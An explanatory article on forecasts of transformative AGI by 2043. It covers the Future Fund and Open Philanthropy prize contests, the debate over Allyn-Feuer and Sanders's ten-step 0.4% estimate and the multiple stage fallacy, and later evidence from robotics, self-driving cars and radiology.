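# The probability of transformative AGI by 2043: how low and high forecasts have been argued

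## What does "transformative AGI by 2043" mean, and why that year?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people can do. Researchers define it in different ways, and they have disagreed for decades about when it will be built. They call a forecast of that date a timeline, and careful forecasters give a probability for each date instead of naming a single year. These forecasts matter because governments, companies and charities would spend their money differently if they expected AGI in ten years rather than a hundred.

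In 2022 and 2023, two philanthropic funders offered prizes for arguments about how likely AGI is to exist by 1 January 2043. The people who set the question and judged the answers put the probability between 10% and nearly 50%. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put it at 0.4% in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Some of that gap comes from disagreement about technology and some from how strictly Allyn-Feuer and Sanders read the question, so it helps to examine the wording before comparing the numbers.

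### The two contests

The first funder was the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it announced prizes for work that would change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who was responsible for the fund's views in the announcement, wrote that AI was one of its top priorities and that its spending rested on difficult judgement calls that had received too little scrutiny. He gave probabilities for three of them. He put the chance of AGI arriving by 1 January 2043 at 20%, and by 2100 at 60%. If AGI came by 2070, he saw a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or forfeit much of its future.

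These were Beckstead's own odds, not the fund's collective view. He meant them as betting odds, so someone who holds 20% should be about equally willing to take either side of a bet at four to one. He reached the 20% by blending several rough models, which gave a trapezoid-shaped distribution with about twice as much weight on the years just ahead as on the last years of the century.

The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved its estimate for 2043 down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. A panel of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) would review some of the entries and could recommend awards that the fund had failed to make. Beckstead conceded that, without this check, entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit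 that it had been a mistake.

The year 2043 comes from this announcement. Beckstead was asking about "the next 20 years", and the contest was to stay open until 23 December 2022, so the period ends at the start of 2043. No technical milestone falls in that year, but the choice still affects the answer because a delay can push AGI past a fixed deadline. A war that holds up chip production for three years hardly affects the forecast of someone who expects AGI in 2030, but it greatly affects the forecast of someone who expects it in 2042. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, so they don't consider it a fantasy.

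The Future Fund's contest collapsed that autumn. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the fund's staff had resigned on 10 November and that they had written that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, according to Morris (2022), in *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*. Writing in a personal capacity, Beckstead then added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

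Before the end of the year, another grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), promised a new contest with less money and different judges, so that the work people had already put into their entries would not go to waste. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) opened the contest on 10 March 2023 with two questions. One was the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043, the same date as in the earlier contest. The other was the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control, given that AGI arrives by 2070.

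The accompanying rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023) set aside $225,000 for six prizes of between $25,000 and $50,000. An anonymous panel of the funder's employees would judge the essays. The panelists' own estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The Future Fund's prize thresholds used the same two numbers, but those marked how far an entrant had to move one person's opinion. Two thirds of an essay's mark depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the remaining third on whether it clarified the underlying concepts.

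Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not win a prize. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for an essay arguing from interest rates that financial markets do not expect AGI soon. Quintin Pope won the other first prize. David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff won second prizes, and Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won third prizes. Only the essay on markets was mainly about timing; the other five were about the danger from AI. Separately from the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament.

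The 0.4% estimate didn't win a prize, but this is little evidence that it is wrong, because the prizes measured usefulness to a particular group of readers, which is only loosely related to correctness. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners, and that the judges had sometimes rewarded a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected.

### What the contest counted as AGI

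Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that "can quickly and affordably be trained" to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks", and to do them "at roughly human cost or less". Each part of this definition excludes some systems that people might otherwise call AGI.

*Quickly* refers to learning time. A person can learn a new job in weeks or, for harder professions, years. A system that could master any occupation, but only after decades of practice in each, would not qualify.

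*Affordably* refers to the cost of that learning. If teaching the system bookkeeping cost more than any accounting firm could earn back, the ability would exist only in theory.

The phrase *nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks* makes this definition much broader than the usual sense of AGI. It covers physical work, such as nursing, plumbing and harvesting, as well as desk work. An AI manager that pays people to do the physical work has not automated it. "Strategically" adds tasks that matter for power as well as for income, such as military planning.

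The condition *at roughly human cost or less* applies to running the system once it has learned. An AI that did an accountant's work perfectly for $5,000 an hour would be a major scientific achievement, but firms would still hire accountants.

Looser definitions drop one or more of these conditions. "Human-level AI" usually means a system that matches people at mental work, regardless of what it costs or whether it can do physical work. "Transformative AI" means AI of any design whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it matches human abilities. A set of narrow systems that greatly sped up science might be transformative without being general. A general system might also be too expensive to use, in which case it would change society very little.

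In a footnote, Open Philanthropy called AGI "a notoriously thorny concept to define precisely" and said that its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI. It also welcomed essays about transformative AI, human-level AI or PASTA, an acronym that Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky uses for a process that automates scientific and technological advancement. Entrants could therefore choose a demanding target or a fairly lenient one and still address the contest question.

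### The stricter question that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the demanding definition. According to their paper, both had relevant experience. Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics from the University of Michigan and in 2023 was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders wrote his doctorate in applied physics at Stanford on possible successors to the silicon transistor, advised semiconductor companies as a management consultant, and by 2023 was a research engineer at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He had also placed well in several forecasting competitions. The paper presents their own views, not OpenAI's.

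Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call their target *transformative AGI*. Their definition keeps the breadth and cost limit of the one in Open Philanthropy's contest, which concerns what AI *can be trained* to do, but adds that AI must actually be doing most of the world's work by the deadline. One laboratory could satisfy the contest's definition by demonstrating a single machine able to do any job. Transformative AGI also requires people to have built the chips, power stations and robots for an enormous number of such machines, without being stopped by war or law.

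The two authors use $25 an hour as shorthand for "roughly human cost". Beckstead had already used the figure in describing a world where, for any job that any person can do, some computer program can do the same job for "$25/hr or less". It comes to $50,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours. A surgeon costs far more than that and a farm labourer in a poor country far less, so a single price is only a stand-in for a whole range of wages. The price is per hour of human work, not machine time. An AI that costs $200 an hour to run but does ten hours of a person's work in that time therefore costs $20 an hour by this measure, which is below the threshold.

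AI could advance dramatically without meeting this definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders exclude superhuman AGI that is too expensive to run widely, even if no one disputes that it has been achieved. They also exclude cheap but uneven AI, which might write software and legal briefs for pennies but be unable to run a kitchen. AI that did half of all valuable tasks would not count either, though that would be an economic upheaval by any ordinary standard. Their 0.4% estimate is compatible with expecting all of these before 2043, and they do anticipate stunning advances.

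There is a decent case for the strict reading. Under Beckstead's original definition, AGI would count as developed once AI systems powered a transformation as profound as the one that cheap, fully substitutable labour would bring, and AI would have to be built in quantity to transform an economy. The cost condition also supports the strict reading. If AI able to do any job existed but the world had chips for only a few thousand copies, buyers would bid the price of each copy far above $25 an hour, so AI has to be plentiful to be cheap in practice.

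The case against draws on the same documents. Beckstead allowed that AI might bring about a comparable transformation without replacing people in every job, and he thought that Karnofsky's PASTA would probably qualify. He also counted human extinction caused by AI as meeting the definition, whatever happened to economic growth. Open Philanthropy's footnote focuses on the threat from advanced AI, which does not obviously depend on cheap robots. A very capable system that costs thousands of dollars an hour and runs in a handful of data centres could be what the funder was worried about, but it would not be transformative AGI as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the term.

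The rules were loose enough to allow either reading, but the difference limits what anyone can conclude from comparing the paper's 0.4% with the judges' 10% to 45%. The judges gave their odds anonymously, so an outsider cannot tell how many of them had worldwide deployment in mind. A judge who was thinking of capability instead could accept every factual claim in the paper and still keep an estimate many times higher.

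### The units of the argument

An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. If the cost of an hour of AI work falls from $2,500 to $25, it has fallen by two orders of magnitude. Forecasters use orders of magnitude because their estimates of what AGI would need often differ by factors of thousands or millions, so a doubling matters little.

A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, a one followed by fifteen zeros. In a day, it can perform nearly 10^20 FLOP.

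*Training* is the computation that produces a model, and *inference* is the computation used each time the model runs. A company pays for training once, however many customers it later serves, but it pays for inference for every hour of work. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour. If the AI needs ten chips to do what one worker does in the same time, it costs $20 an hour and meets the $25 condition. If it needs a thousand chips, it costs $2,000 an hour, which is 80 times the limit, and cheaper training would not lower that cost.

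The last idea, *conditional probability*, is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Say there is a 50% chance that somebody invents AI able to do most jobs. If that happens, investors will probably pay for the chip factories needed to run it, say with a probability of 80%. If it does not, construction on that scale is unlikely, say 10%. The chance of getting both the invention and the factories is 50% times 80%, or 40%. Without knowing whether the invention happens, the chance of the factories is 45%, and a forecaster who multiplied by that figure instead of 80% would wrongly get 22.5%. This mistake is harder to spot in a calculation with more steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities, and much of the dispute over their result is about whether each one is really conditional on the earlier steps.

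## How did one forecast arrive at 0.4%, and is multiplying ten steps sound?

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten steps that must all happen by 2043. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiply the ten numbers. This kind of forecast is a cascade, and its appeal is that a critic can point to the exact number that seems wrong.

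### The ten steps

| Group | Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Software | People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Hardware | Running AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Hardware | Companies develop cheap, good robots and build them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
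| Hardware | Companies massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Derailments | Regulation does not push AGI past the deadline | 70% | 0.74% |
| Derailments | AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Derailments | War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Derailments | Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Derailments | Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The two software steps multiply to 24%, the three hardware steps to about 4.4%, and the five derailment steps, which cover events such as wars, regulation and pandemics, to about 38%. The hardware steps lower the estimate most, and the cost step lowers it more than any other single step. Software and hardware together give 1.1%, so someone who thinks the forecast is far too pessimistic about derailment can raise the total to 1.1% at most by changing those five steps.

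Sanders explained in the online discussion of the essay that the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, not the chance of peace. He said he expects most wars, pandemics and depressions not to cause such a delay.

### How far the total moves

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to enter their own probabilities, and predict that readers will struggle to get above 10% without using values that feel unreasonable. Even 3% seems unlikely to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

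If all ten steps had the same probability, it would have to be 58% to produce a total of 0.4%, 70% to produce 3%, and 79% to produce 10%. So a forecaster who is about 20 points more optimistic at every step ends up with a total 25 times higher. Changing one step at a time has a much smaller effect, as these recalculations show:

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| The cost step rises from 16% to between 26% and 36% | 0.65% to 0.9% |
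| Robots are unnecessary | 0.7% |
| Nothing can derail progress | 1.1% |
| Robots and extra chips and power are unnecessary | 1.4% |
| The cost step is certain | 2.5% |
| The cost limit and robots are unnecessary | 4.2% |
| All three hardware steps are unnecessary | 9% |
| The chance of failure halves at every step | 12% |

The first change in the table comes from a concession by Sanders, who said he could fairly easily come to accept a somewhat lower estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain. Cutting the estimate by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of the cost step, but the total would still be below 1%. He said the total would also stay below 1% for a reader who thinks robots are unnecessary and sets that step to 100%.

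The 1.4% figure matters most for the dispute over definitions, because it is the estimate if transformative AGI only has to exist at an affordable price and doesn't have to be at work throughout the economy. Dropping the deployment requirement makes the estimate three and a half times as high as the original 0.4%, but the lowest of the contest judges' own estimates, about 10%, is still seven times as high as that. Dropping the cost limit as well gives 9%, close to the judges' lowest estimate. The two software steps alone give 24%, well inside the judges' range. The requirement for cheap labour therefore explains more of the gap than the requirement for deployment does.

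These recalculations are a little unfair to the authors' critics, because they leave the remaining probabilities unchanged. If AGI did not need a huge expansion of chip production, a war that closed chip factories would threaten it less, and the 70% chance that war doesn't derail AGI should rise. The figure without deployment, using the authors' own beliefs throughout, is therefore probably somewhat above 1.4%.

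The paper's forecast for 2100 is 41%. Ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 91% to give that total. The product of ten probabilities will therefore be tiny unless most of them are close to 100%.

Asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% "without much thought". He pictures the probability of success as an S-shaped curve, very low in the near term and then rising steeply. He thought twenty years was probably too short to reach the steep part, but he was much more open-minded about forty. Ten more years raise his estimate from 0.4% to 3%, a factor of seven or eight, so the forecast depends heavily on a deadline that one funder happened to choose. If his sense of the pace were off by a decade, that error would matter more than most of the individual steps.

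### When multiplication is valid

The multiplication itself is a theorem of probability, in which P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The same rule extends to ten events, however closely they are connected, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier successes. Several commenters on the essay objected that multiplying probabilities requires independent events, but that is true only of unconditional probabilities.

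Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name two ways a forecaster can still go wrong. The forecaster may overlook parallel paths to the same outcome, and so treat a step as necessary when it isn't. Or the forecaster may write down unconditional probabilities while believing them to be conditional.

The best-known example of the second mistake is *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom*, published in August 2015 by Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

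One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance do happen, but the reasoning behind this forecast was flawed. If Trump was still leading after months of press scrutiny and the first state primaries, his supporters would have shown that they did not desert him under pressure. His chance of surviving the fifth stage, given that he had survived four, should therefore have been well above 50%.

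Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this pattern the *multiple stage fallacy*. By listing enough stages, he wrote, "you can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero". He argued that forecasters adjust too little for the success of earlier stages, overlook other routes to the outcome, and are reluctant to use extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 97% chance, their joint chance is about 74%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% gets about 20%, even though each estimate looks reasonable by itself.

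Weak conditioning can make the product of ten probabilities far too low. Suppose a project needs ten steps, and the world is equally likely to be an easy one, where each step has a 90% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 40% chance. All ten steps succeed with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, in the easy world and 0.4^10, or about 0.01%, in the hard world. The true joint chance is the average of the two, about 17%. A forecaster who doesn't condition on earlier successes would give every step the average chance, 65%, and get 0.65^10, or about 1.3%.

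A forecaster who considers each step in isolation would give every step its average chance of 65%. That yields 0.65^10, or about 1.3%, which is thirteen times too low. The correct conditional probabilities start at 65% and rise to 75%, 82%, 86%, 88% and so on towards 90%, because each success is evidence that the world is the easy one. Multiplying them gives the correct answer, 17%.

Some commenters wanted a margin of error around the 0.4%, and one suggested, half joking, a range from 0.1% to 50%. Sanders replied that the event will either happen or not, and that 0.4% already includes the authors' uncertainty. He is right if their possible errors at the ten steps are independent, because the average of the product then equals the product of the averages. But if one mistaken belief, such as one about the general pace of AI progress, would make most of the ten numbers too low together, the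 average of the product is higher than the product of the averages, as in the example of the two worlds. A forecaster who admits to that kind of doubt has to raise the total.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to condition their estimates properly. They assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI builds chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does, and that it has invented very cheap and efficient chips. Sanders said that his unconditional forecast for chip production would be "much, much lower" than the 46% in the table. Other adjustments lower the forecast, because they think such a world faces higher risks from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, though a lower risk from natural pandemics.

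It is harder to tell whether they adjusted enough. The easy-and-hard-world example suggests that later steps should tend to have higher probabilities, yet the third step, lowering the cost, gets only 16% after two software successes. This alone doesn't show that they adjusted too little, because the cost step may be much harder than the others. But the 16% is supposed to apply to a world that has already invented algorithms for AGI and a way for it to learn faster than people do, where a great many capable people and machines would probably be working on the cost.

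Sanders gave a reason for limiting how much the earlier steps can help the later ones. If training the first AGI takes an enormous number of chips, that AGI cannot help build the factories that make them. A forecaster can assume help only from earlier AI systems, such as narrow AI or a human-level system that is very expensive to run. This reasoning is sound, but how much those systems would speed things up is an empirical question. Sanders and Christiano, the essay's most detailed critic, agreed that their biggest disagreement was probably about how fast AI improves itself.

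### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI before founding the non-profit Alignment Research Center, wrote the long comment that opens the discussion of the essay. He called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires every step to succeed when a big success at one step could make up for a shortfall at another.

Christiano compared the method to a mistake about normal distributions, or bell curves. The sum of five independent, normally distributed quantities has a 50% chance of being above its average. Someone who requires each of the five to be above its own average will instead multiply five probabilities of 1/2 and get 1/32, or about 3%.

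Multiplying the probabilities of separate technical requirements can understate the chance of success when a large gain in one area makes up for a small gain in another. Suppose cheap, large-scale AI labour needs a 10,000-fold improvement, and gains in software multiply with gains in chip supply. A forecaster who requires a 100-fold gain in each, and gives each a 50% chance, gets 25%. But software that is 1,000 times better needs only ten times the chips. If the two gains are independent, and each is as likely to fall short of 100-fold by any given factor as to exceed it by that factor, the chance of a combined 10,000-fold gain is 50%.

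Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities and that their framework therefore dealt with the problem. Christiano replied, "Talking about conditional probabilities doesn't help." He is right on this point. In the example of the five bell curves, the second quantity still has a 1/2 chance of being above average if the first one is. All five conditional probabilities are correct, and so is their product, 1/32, but the five quantities don't all need to be above average. Careful conditioning fixes the error in Silver's forecast, but not the error of requiring conditions that don't all need to hold.

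How far the essay makes this mistake is harder to judge. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism in a later edit, after noticing that the essay includes the possibility of AI far more efficient than the brain, and that this possibility is central to its result. Sanders added that the chip production forecast is an average over a wide range of computing needs, so a world with very efficient AI needs fewer chips in the model. The model therefore already includes the trade-off between computing needs and chip production, and the remaining dispute is about how much weight the efficient cases deserve.

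The trade-off is harder to see in the robot step, which has a single probability even though, as Christiano pointed out, the quality of robot needed depends on the AI that controls it. He thought a very powerful AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies better than any human's.

He also had trouble working out what some of the steps meant, and the 60% for algorithms puzzled him most. He thought the methods of 2023 or even 2013 might be enough with unlimited computing power, so a 40% chance of failure by 2043 seemed odd to him. Sanders explained that the algorithms have to be able to learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute".

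That answer also risks double counting. If success at the first step already means learning in a realistic time with realistic computing power, then the first probability already reflects much of the difficulty in the next two steps, which concern learning speed and running cost. The second and third probabilities should then be higher than they would be for an algorithm we knew nothing about. The forecast may allow for this, but 40% and 16% look too low to include such an adjustment.

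Christiano suspected similar double-counting in Sanders's use of self-driving cars. Sanders had cited their slow progress as a sign both that the algorithms were missing and that learning from the real world takes a long time. If either explanation is enough to account for the slow progress, that progress is weaker evidence for the other.

When Sanders asked Christiano for his own ten probabilities, Christiano declined, saying he did not know well enough what the events were. Sanders had complained, with some justice, that criticizing a forecast is easier than making one. But the main advantage of splitting a forecast into steps is that people can dispute one probability at a time, and they can't do that if even a careful reader cannot tell what each probability refers to.

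### Steps that could only lower the answer

The bottom half of the table includes only ways that world events could delay AGI, and omits ways they could speed it up. A war over Taiwan, for example, might also set off an AI arms race. One commenter estimated a chance of about 20% that an invasion would make transformative AI more likely, but the table's row for war counts only the delay it could cause.

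Another commenter proposed making the model symmetrical by adding "rerailments", which are extreme events that put a lagging world back on schedule. The commenter suggested an international race for AGI, an expensive superintelligent system that supplies the missing scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. Suppose each has a 5% chance of succeeding in a world that would otherwise miss the deadline. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, which raises the total for 2043 from 0.4% to roughly 14%.

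The same commenter acknowledged that 5% is probably too generous. If the essay is right about the first five steps, most worlds miss the deadline by decades, and getting them back on schedule is much harder than delaying a world that is barely on time. But even with 1% for each rerailment, the total is about 3.3%, eight times the essay's 0.4%. Sanders accepted the point. He wrote that the essay had not explicitly given these scenarios any probability, and that doing so is "very reasonable" and produces much higher numbers.

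This concession is bigger than its tone suggests. The paper had answered the charge that it missed some paths to AGI by arguing that its steps are generic and make no rigid assumptions about which algorithms or designs will succeed. Its one admitted strong assumption, which few critics dispute, is that AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors made in expensive factories. But generic steps only allow for unexpected technical routes, not for unexpectedly fast progress.

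Any forecast as low as 0.4% is vulnerable to the possibility that its model is wrong. A reader might be 90% sure that the ten-step model is sound, and put the probability at 20% if it isn't. The reader's overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.4% plus 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%. Most of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so improving the numbers inside the model would hardly change the estimate.

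Sanders argued that Christiano was the one claiming to know a lot, because he treated AGI algorithms and rapid self-improvement as very likely. None of the ten numbers reflects great confidence, Sanders said, and their product is small because the authors are unsure about each step. That is a fair description of the individual numbers. But the essay also confidently claims that all ten conditions are needed, and none of the numbers in the table accounts for doubt about that claim.

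In this forecast, the first five steps together have only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, so if they do happen, they probably happen just before the deadline. One commenter asked how war or regulation could then have a 62% chance of derailing AGI in the few months left. Sanders clarified that the derailments come earlier. The first five numbers give the chance that AGI arrives on time if nothing goes badly wrong, and the other five give the chance that nothing does, in a world that would otherwise get AGI on time.

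This resolves the puzzle, but it makes the two halves of the table depend on each other, since a short delay matters only if AGI was due close to the deadline. Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer give high odds of derailment partly because they expect AGI, if it comes at all, to come shortly before 2043. A reader who is more optimistic about software and hardware should therefore also raise the probabilities of avoiding derailment by war, regulation and the other events. Replacing the numbers one at a time, as Sanders and Allyn-Feuer invite readers to do, leaves out this adjustment and keeps the final probability too low.

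### Does breaking a forecast into steps make it more accurate?

Psychologists have found errors in both directions. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble replaced each time, to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed 48% of the time and the single draw 50%. People seem to judge the probability of a long series of events by how likely each event is. That supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who say their result is much lower than their intuition would suggest. An unaided guess about AGI may well be too high, because people overlook how many steps must all succeed.

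Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) found the opposite danger in *Fault Trees*. They gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with several important branches missing from some copies. People with the shortened diagram should have given much more probability to "all other problems", but they gave it only a little more. Even experienced mechanics made this mistake. A list directs attention to what is on it, and if that also applies to a list of obstacles, readers of the ten steps will think too little about routes to transformative AGI that bypass some of them.

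In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether people estimate unfamiliar quantities better by splitting them into factors and multiplying. Splitting improved estimates of quantities that were extreme and very uncertain, but often made other estimates worse. The result applies only loosely to AGI forecasts because the study used quantities with known answers, not probabilities of future events.

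None of this research tests a ten-step forecast of a new technology twenty years ahead, and examples from real forecasting are scarce. One commenter in the discussion thought Yudkowsky had been too quick to call the pattern a fallacy on the basis of two cases: Silver's forecast and the commenter's own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work, which nobody can score yet. The commenter pointed out that businesses routinely multiply probabilities this way to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works better for them than a single overall guess.

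But a business of that kind measures the conditional probabilities directly, because it has watched thousands of visitors go through each stage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to imagine theirs. In Silver's forecast, the closest comparison to their situation, the imagined probabilities were too low.

Christiano doubted that the method would do well on historical cases, but said that evidence of its success would outweigh his doubts. He asked which of Sanders's past forecasts resembled this one. Sanders recalled questions such as how efficient solar cells would become and when Amazon would offer drone delivery, most of them with horizons of months to years. He advised against putting much weight on his record, which he attributed to common sense, time and luck. The record is good evidence that he can tell a 3% chance from a 30% one, but it is little evidence of how well he can forecast cascades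 that run for two decades.

### Bets and later statements

A bet on the 0.4% itself would take until 2043 to settle, so Christiano offered to bet on self-driving cars instead. He put the chance of human-level driving by 2033 at well over 50% and perhaps 80%. He defined human-level as trading off speed and accidents about as well as a tourist driving in a random American city. He admitted he had lost an earlier bet on the subject. In 2017 his middle estimate was that the public would be able to hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, but by then they could do so in at most one.

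Sanders replied that he was more than 99% sure the tourist was still the better driver in 2023, and gave the tourist a 75% chance of keeping the lead in 2030. That is compatible with Christiano's 80% for 2033, so the two may have disagreed more about what progress in self-driving implies for AGI than about the progress itself.

He also said what would change his mind. Driverless taxis all over the United States by 2030, with few elsewhere, would fit his existing view. Cars that could quickly learn the signs and rules of new places, and so spread rapidly across all countries, would surprise him and be a strong reason to raise his odds of AGI. Taxis that still had trouble in crowded car parks in 2030 would be a reason to lower his odds.

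After the essay came out in June 2023, Sanders acknowledged possible problems with several of its inputs. He said the estimated risk from a war over Taiwan might be too high, because he and Allyn-Feuer had in mind today's concentration of chip factories, not the wider spread that a huge expansion would bring. He wished they had discussed how quickly AGI's need for computing power will fall, since "AGI needs are not a fixed target". He was also open to a higher number for learning speed, though he said Allyn-Feuer was more pessimistic about that step.

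In those replies, Sanders said that the odds of AGI by 2043, as opposed to transformative AGI, are "much, much higher" than 0.4%. He also said the authors would have given a higher forecast under a looser definition, such as AI as smart as people or AI that more than doubles the world's output. He did not offer a new total for 2043.

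## Can AI learn nearly every human job in time?

The first two of the ten steps concern software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 60% chance that people will find the algorithms for transformative AGI by 2043 and, if they do, a 40% chance that they will find a way to train AI faster than people learn. Even if both steps were certain, the overall probability would rise only from 0.4% to about 1.7%. Both estimates rest largely on examples of what AI could not do in mid-2023, and events since then have tested those examples.

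### Four tasks that should have been easy

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* supports its 60% estimate with four tasks that it calls "far, far easier than anything approaching AGI". Researchers had worked on these tasks for a decade or more without the success they expected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that the algorithms lacked something fundamental that nobody could identify.

The first task is walking. An ant has about 250,000 neurons and walks almost as soon as it becomes an adult. In 2023 the best walking robots came from Boston Dynamics, which had spent thirty years writing explicit control rules. Robots that walked with a single neural network (software that learns by adjusting its internal connections) were slow and often tripped on flat floors, even after long practice in simulation. Christiano asked why the hand-written rules shouldn't count. Evolution designed the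 ant's controller directly, so an engineered controller seems a fair comparison. Later events have also weakened this warning more than the others. In April 2025 a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing, with human handlers beside it.

The second task is simulating a worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the connections between them. Leaders of the OpenWorm project expected a working simulation by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest, but in 2023 the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat. In 2024 a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a simulated worm that wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag, though it models fewer than half of the neurons. Even before this result, OpenWorm's failure was weak evidence about AGI. A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each neuron affects the next, so the project may have failed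 because biological data was missing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves don't expect AGI to come from simulating brains.

Driving is a better test, because it is a real job and companies had spent about $100 billion trying to automate it. The paper lists 31 dated predictions of self-driving cars, the earliest from 1940. By 2023, 27 of them had proved too optimistic, and seven of those were by Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders blamed the missed predictions on the huge variety of rare situations on the road and the cost of learning from real driving. They also noted that Uber and Lyft had abandoned their self-driving projects, Argo AI had shut down, and investors valued Waymo, the market leader, at only $30 billion.

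Waymo has since become a large taxi service. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and investors valued it at $126 billion. Baidu's service in China had reached 250,000 rides a week in October 2025. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. This shows that AI can drive reliably on busy city streets, which the paper had treated as an open question, though Waymo chose where its cars drive and they might not be able to replace human drivers everywhere. The pessimists were right about many of the companies. General Motors, for example, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

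Some predictions about self-driving cars missed by much more than others. In 2012 one of Google's founders predicted self-driving cars by 2017. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and ran a sizeable business by 2025, so that prediction was three to eight years early. If a forecast of AGI in 2030 were wrong by the same amount, AGI would still arrive by 2038, before the deadline. The predictions made between 1940 and 1973 were wrong by decades, and an error that large would put AGI after 2043. These missed predictions therefore count heavily against AGI by 2043 only if today's AGI forecasts resemble the early predictions about cars more than the later ones.

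The fourth task is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms for radiology, but radiologists were in short supply. The paper quotes Kevin Fischer, who had built AI for radiology, on the parts of the job that outsiders miss. Radiologists reason about the brain in three dimensions, can recognise a rare condition after seeing it once, and spend much of their time talking to other doctors. Test scores had also misled people. For example, an algorithm can score well by recognising the patient if scans from the same person appear in both the training data and the test.

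Hinton's ten years have passed, and this warning still holds. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, although it was using over 250 AI models. Hinton told Lohr that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025. These figures show that AI can become good at a job's most visible task without being able to do the whole job. They don't prove that AI reads scans badly, since liability rules and a growing number of scans also keep radiologists employed.

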